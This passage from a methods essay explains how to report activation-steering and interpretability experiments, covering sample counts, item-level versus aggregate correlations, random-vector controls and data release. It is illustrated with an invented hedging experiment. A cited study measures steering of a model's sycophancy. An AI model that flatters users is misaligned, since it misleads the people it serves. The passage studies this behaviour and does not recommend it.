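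**Counts.** The experiment has one model, one steering vector, one layer, five strengths, 200 questions, 1,000 answers and 100,000 tokens. The n for ρ is 5. Some papers already make n easy to find. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tests whether behaviours with more widely separated activations are easier to steer, states that its correlation uses 50 points, one per behaviour. It reports no meaningful relationship in either Pearson or Spearman tests.

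*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies models deliberately trained to have an odd habit. Across 19 of them, the models' general knowledge had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with how well one interpretability method revealed the habit. The paper also explains that the 19 models share one base model and have only three habits among them, so readers can tell that they are not 19 independent tests.

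**Correlations at each level.** The Pearson correlation between strength and hedging is 0.97 across the five averages and 0.17 across the 1,000 answers. The within-group correlation has to group answers by question, because answers grouped by strength would all have the same strength. It is 0.32, higher than 0.17 because it excludes the variation that comes from some questions drawing more hedging than others at every strength.

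Luo and colleagues show why both figures are useful. They steered a Qwen model with 960 random directions of three kinds, each scaled to change the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount. They correlated each direction's effect on a measure of sycophancy with its cosine similarity to the real steering vector. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 in the pooled data, but 0.94, 0.84 and 0.16 within the three kinds. Nearly all the cosines in the last kind were between −0.024 and 0.024. With so little variation, the correlation could be low even if similarity mattered.

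The report should include a plot with a thin line for each question and a thick line for the average, drawn on the full scale from 0 to 100 to show the spread. In the invented data, 138 lines slope upwards and 62 downwards. Some of the declines are noise, since each slope depends on only five answers. Sampling several more answers per question would show which declines persist. In a study with a million items, the team could plot a random sample of a few hundred.

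**Uncertainty.** A cluster bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all five answers to each, gives the slope a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.2 points per unit of strength. The averages stay in the same order in only about 80% of the resamples, mainly because the first two are close together. The exact p-value for the ordering is still 0.017, but it is not very informative for steering strengths.

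The highest level the team sampled is questions, so the interval does not apply to other models or subjects. If the team had used all five subjects, it would have had too few to resample and should have reported a separate slope for each.

**Bins and exclusions.** Steering strengths are like bins that the researcher sets in advance. The report should say that the team also tried a strength of 6 and dropped it because a third of the answers were unreadable. If a study groups its data into bins, its researchers can repeat the analysis with half as many bins, with twice as many, and with bins of equal width instead of equal count.

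Printing the number of items in each bin is easy and helps readers check the result. Luo and colleagues do so in a table of steering effects by cosine similarity. The counts add up to 846 of the 960 random directions, so the table omits 114, probably from the gaps between the printed bins around −0.7 and −0.3. The paper describes the curve as rising across its whole range, but readers cannot use the table to check this in the gaps.

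**Effect in natural units.** The rating rises by 10 points out of 100 from the weakest strength to the strongest, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13. The average rating on the same questions was 22 without steering, so the weakest strength had no average effect. Steering in the opposite direction helps check the sign of the effect. In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, the real vector changed the score by 4.2 and its exact opposite by −3.9.

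The choice of unit can also change the conclusion. On 1,024 new factual claims, steering raised the Qwen model's relative score for the intended answer without measurably improving its accuracy. A developer who wants correct answers needs the accuracy result.

**A report should list everything the researchers tried.** The team compared six layers using separate questions, then ran the main experiment at layer 14. It used one vector and one grading prompt. These counts are easy to report if a script records every run, but reconstructing them months later is slow and unreliable. Luo and colleagues kept every failed, aborted and superseded run.

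**Controls.** The team repeats the experiment with 20 random vectors of the same length. Their slopes range from −0.8 to 1.1, so none is as steep as 2.5 in either direction. If k of B random vectors do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

which here is 1/21, or 0.048. The control needs 20,000 extra answers, or 8,000 if the team runs the random vectors only at the weakest and strongest settings and compares the rise between them.

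Running more tests requires more random vectors, because correcting for multiple tests raises the lowest possible p-value. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of random vector and used a threshold of 0.01. With 100 vectors of each kind, the lowest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, or 0.03, so no result could have passed. They increased the number to 320 of each kind. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses only five random vectors, too few for a p-value below 1/6, but it reports how much its results vary between them. Its main standardised effect averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06.

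Beating random vectors is a weaker result than it may appear. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Luo and colleagues found that such directions still produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average, so zero was the wrong baseline. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. The team's control would rule out the idea that any disturbance increases hedging, but many other directions might work nearly as well as the one the team chose.

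Stricter controls can also be hard to interpret. Steering vectors often come from pairs of contrasting examples, and one control randomly swaps the two examples in each pair before averaging their differences. Luo and colleagues made 320 vectors this way. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, so the comparison narrowly failed (p = 0.016), but all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the real vector. It is weak evidence against a vector that some near copies of it have a larger effect, so they recommend reporting the similarities alongside the p-value. They tested only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the results may differ elsewhere.

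A randomised network is an essential control for the team's earlier probe result, but it is useless for this steering experiment because it cannot answer arithmetic questions. As in the BERT experiment, a probe on a randomised network could pick up vocabulary, which might be enough to put five subjects in the right order. To check this, the team could run its saved answers through 20 randomised copies of the model, train the same kind of probe on each, and count how often the correlation reaches 0.97.

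**Data.** The full results fit in a file of 1,000 rows, with columns for question number, strength and rating. Few researchers publish such files. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. But much larger collections are feasible. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items in one format. Researchers often worry that developers will train models on published test questions. The team could release the file without the question text, and others could still recalculate every correlation.

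**The limit of the claim.** Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, name the method that supports it. In the paper itself, researchers should list their assumptions and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. For each core assumption, they should offer a test or sensitivity analysis, or at least say what would count against it. The team set the steering strength itself, so it can make a causal claim about adding this vector. Calling the vector "the uncertainty direction" assumes more, because a vector that made the model more polite or long-winded might also raise hedging ratings.

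With these changes, the abstract would read:

> Adding a vector derived from our uncertainty probe at layer 14 raised the average hedging rating on 200 arithmetic questions. The average was 10 points out of 100 higher at the strongest of five settings than at the weakest (95% interval 7 to 13). Ratings rose with strength for 138 questions and fell for 62, and strength explained 3% of the variance in ratings across the 1,000 answers. None of 20 random vectors had as large an effect. These are average effects for one model and one subject, and do not predict how steering will change a single answer.

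The choice among six layers and the excluded strength can go in the methods section. The caption of the dose-response plot can keep ρ = 1.0, with n = 5 beside it.

### Checklists and ritual

Animal research provides good evidence that researchers can fill in a checklist without changing anything else. More than a thousand journals endorsed the first ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010. Ten years later, according to Percie du Sert and colleagues, only 30% to 40% of publications gave details of randomisation and fewer than 10% justified their sample size. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring a completed checklist with submissions to the journal PLOS ONE did not improve the published papers.

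*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to follow the ARRIVE reporting guidelines, and none came close to full compliance. Only three included a checklist, and some checklist entries did not match the papers they came with.

Shorter checklists have worked better when editors followed them up, which is one reason the 2020 guidelines separate ten essential items from eleven recommended ones. Much interpretability research appears as preprints and blog posts, with no editor to follow up a checklist. A standard for such work should therefore require things that any reader can check, such as the 1,000 rows from which anyone can recalculate the 0.17, rather than a tick next to "we considered aggregation", which nobody can verify.

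A study can answer every question completely and still be unsound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. It recommends keeping guidelines minimal, revising them as researchers learn more, and treating compliance as one consideration among many. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. A list of ten items might have made the differences easier to spot, but it could not have settled which method was better.

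Another reason Hu and colleagues object to static checklists is that later evidence may show that researchers were studying the wrong kind of object and need to return to earlier questions. The same applies to the unit of analysis. If the plot of 200 questions had shown two clear clusters, the team would have needed to go back and ask what distinguished them, even after completing all ten items.

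### Readability

The rewritten abstract is several times as long as the original sentence, and a reader in a hurry may prefer the original. The psychologist who wrote about school lunches similarly argues that unfamiliar statistical methods slow readers down, so he would keep the main text simple and put complicated analyses in an appendix.

Most of the additions are easier to understand than ρ, which takes statistical training to interpret. Any reader can follow "10 points out of 100" or "138 of 200 questions". The abstract needs only the effect, the number of items and the limit of the claim. Alternative bins, the other correlations and the full list of layers can go in an appendix.

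Burnell and colleagues caution that dividing data into smaller groups can produce patterns by chance. If the team split its 200 questions by length, topic, difficulty and wording, it would probably find some group in which steering appeared to backfire. The team could reduce that risk by choosing the groups in advance, correcting for the number of comparisons and using more questions.

### A short version for exploratory work

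On the first day of a project, the team may want to try 30 layers and post a promising plot for colleagues. Twenty random vectors per layer would be a poor use of its time. An exploratory report can be much shorter if it includes four things:

- what each point represents and how many there are
- the item-level correlation
- how many layers, metrics and vectors the researchers tried
- the word "exploratory"

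For the steering experiment, a post written after the comparison of layers might say:

> In this exploratory analysis, average hedging rises with steering strength across all five strengths tested (ρ = 1.0, n = 5 averages of 50 answers each). Across the 250 individual answers, the correlation is weaker (r = 0.15). We report the best of six layers and have not yet tested random vectors.

Such a report takes a few minutes to write, and colleagues can see from it which check to run next. The team should save every answer's rating from the beginning, even if it publishes only the short version, because it cannot recover the item-level correlation from the averages.
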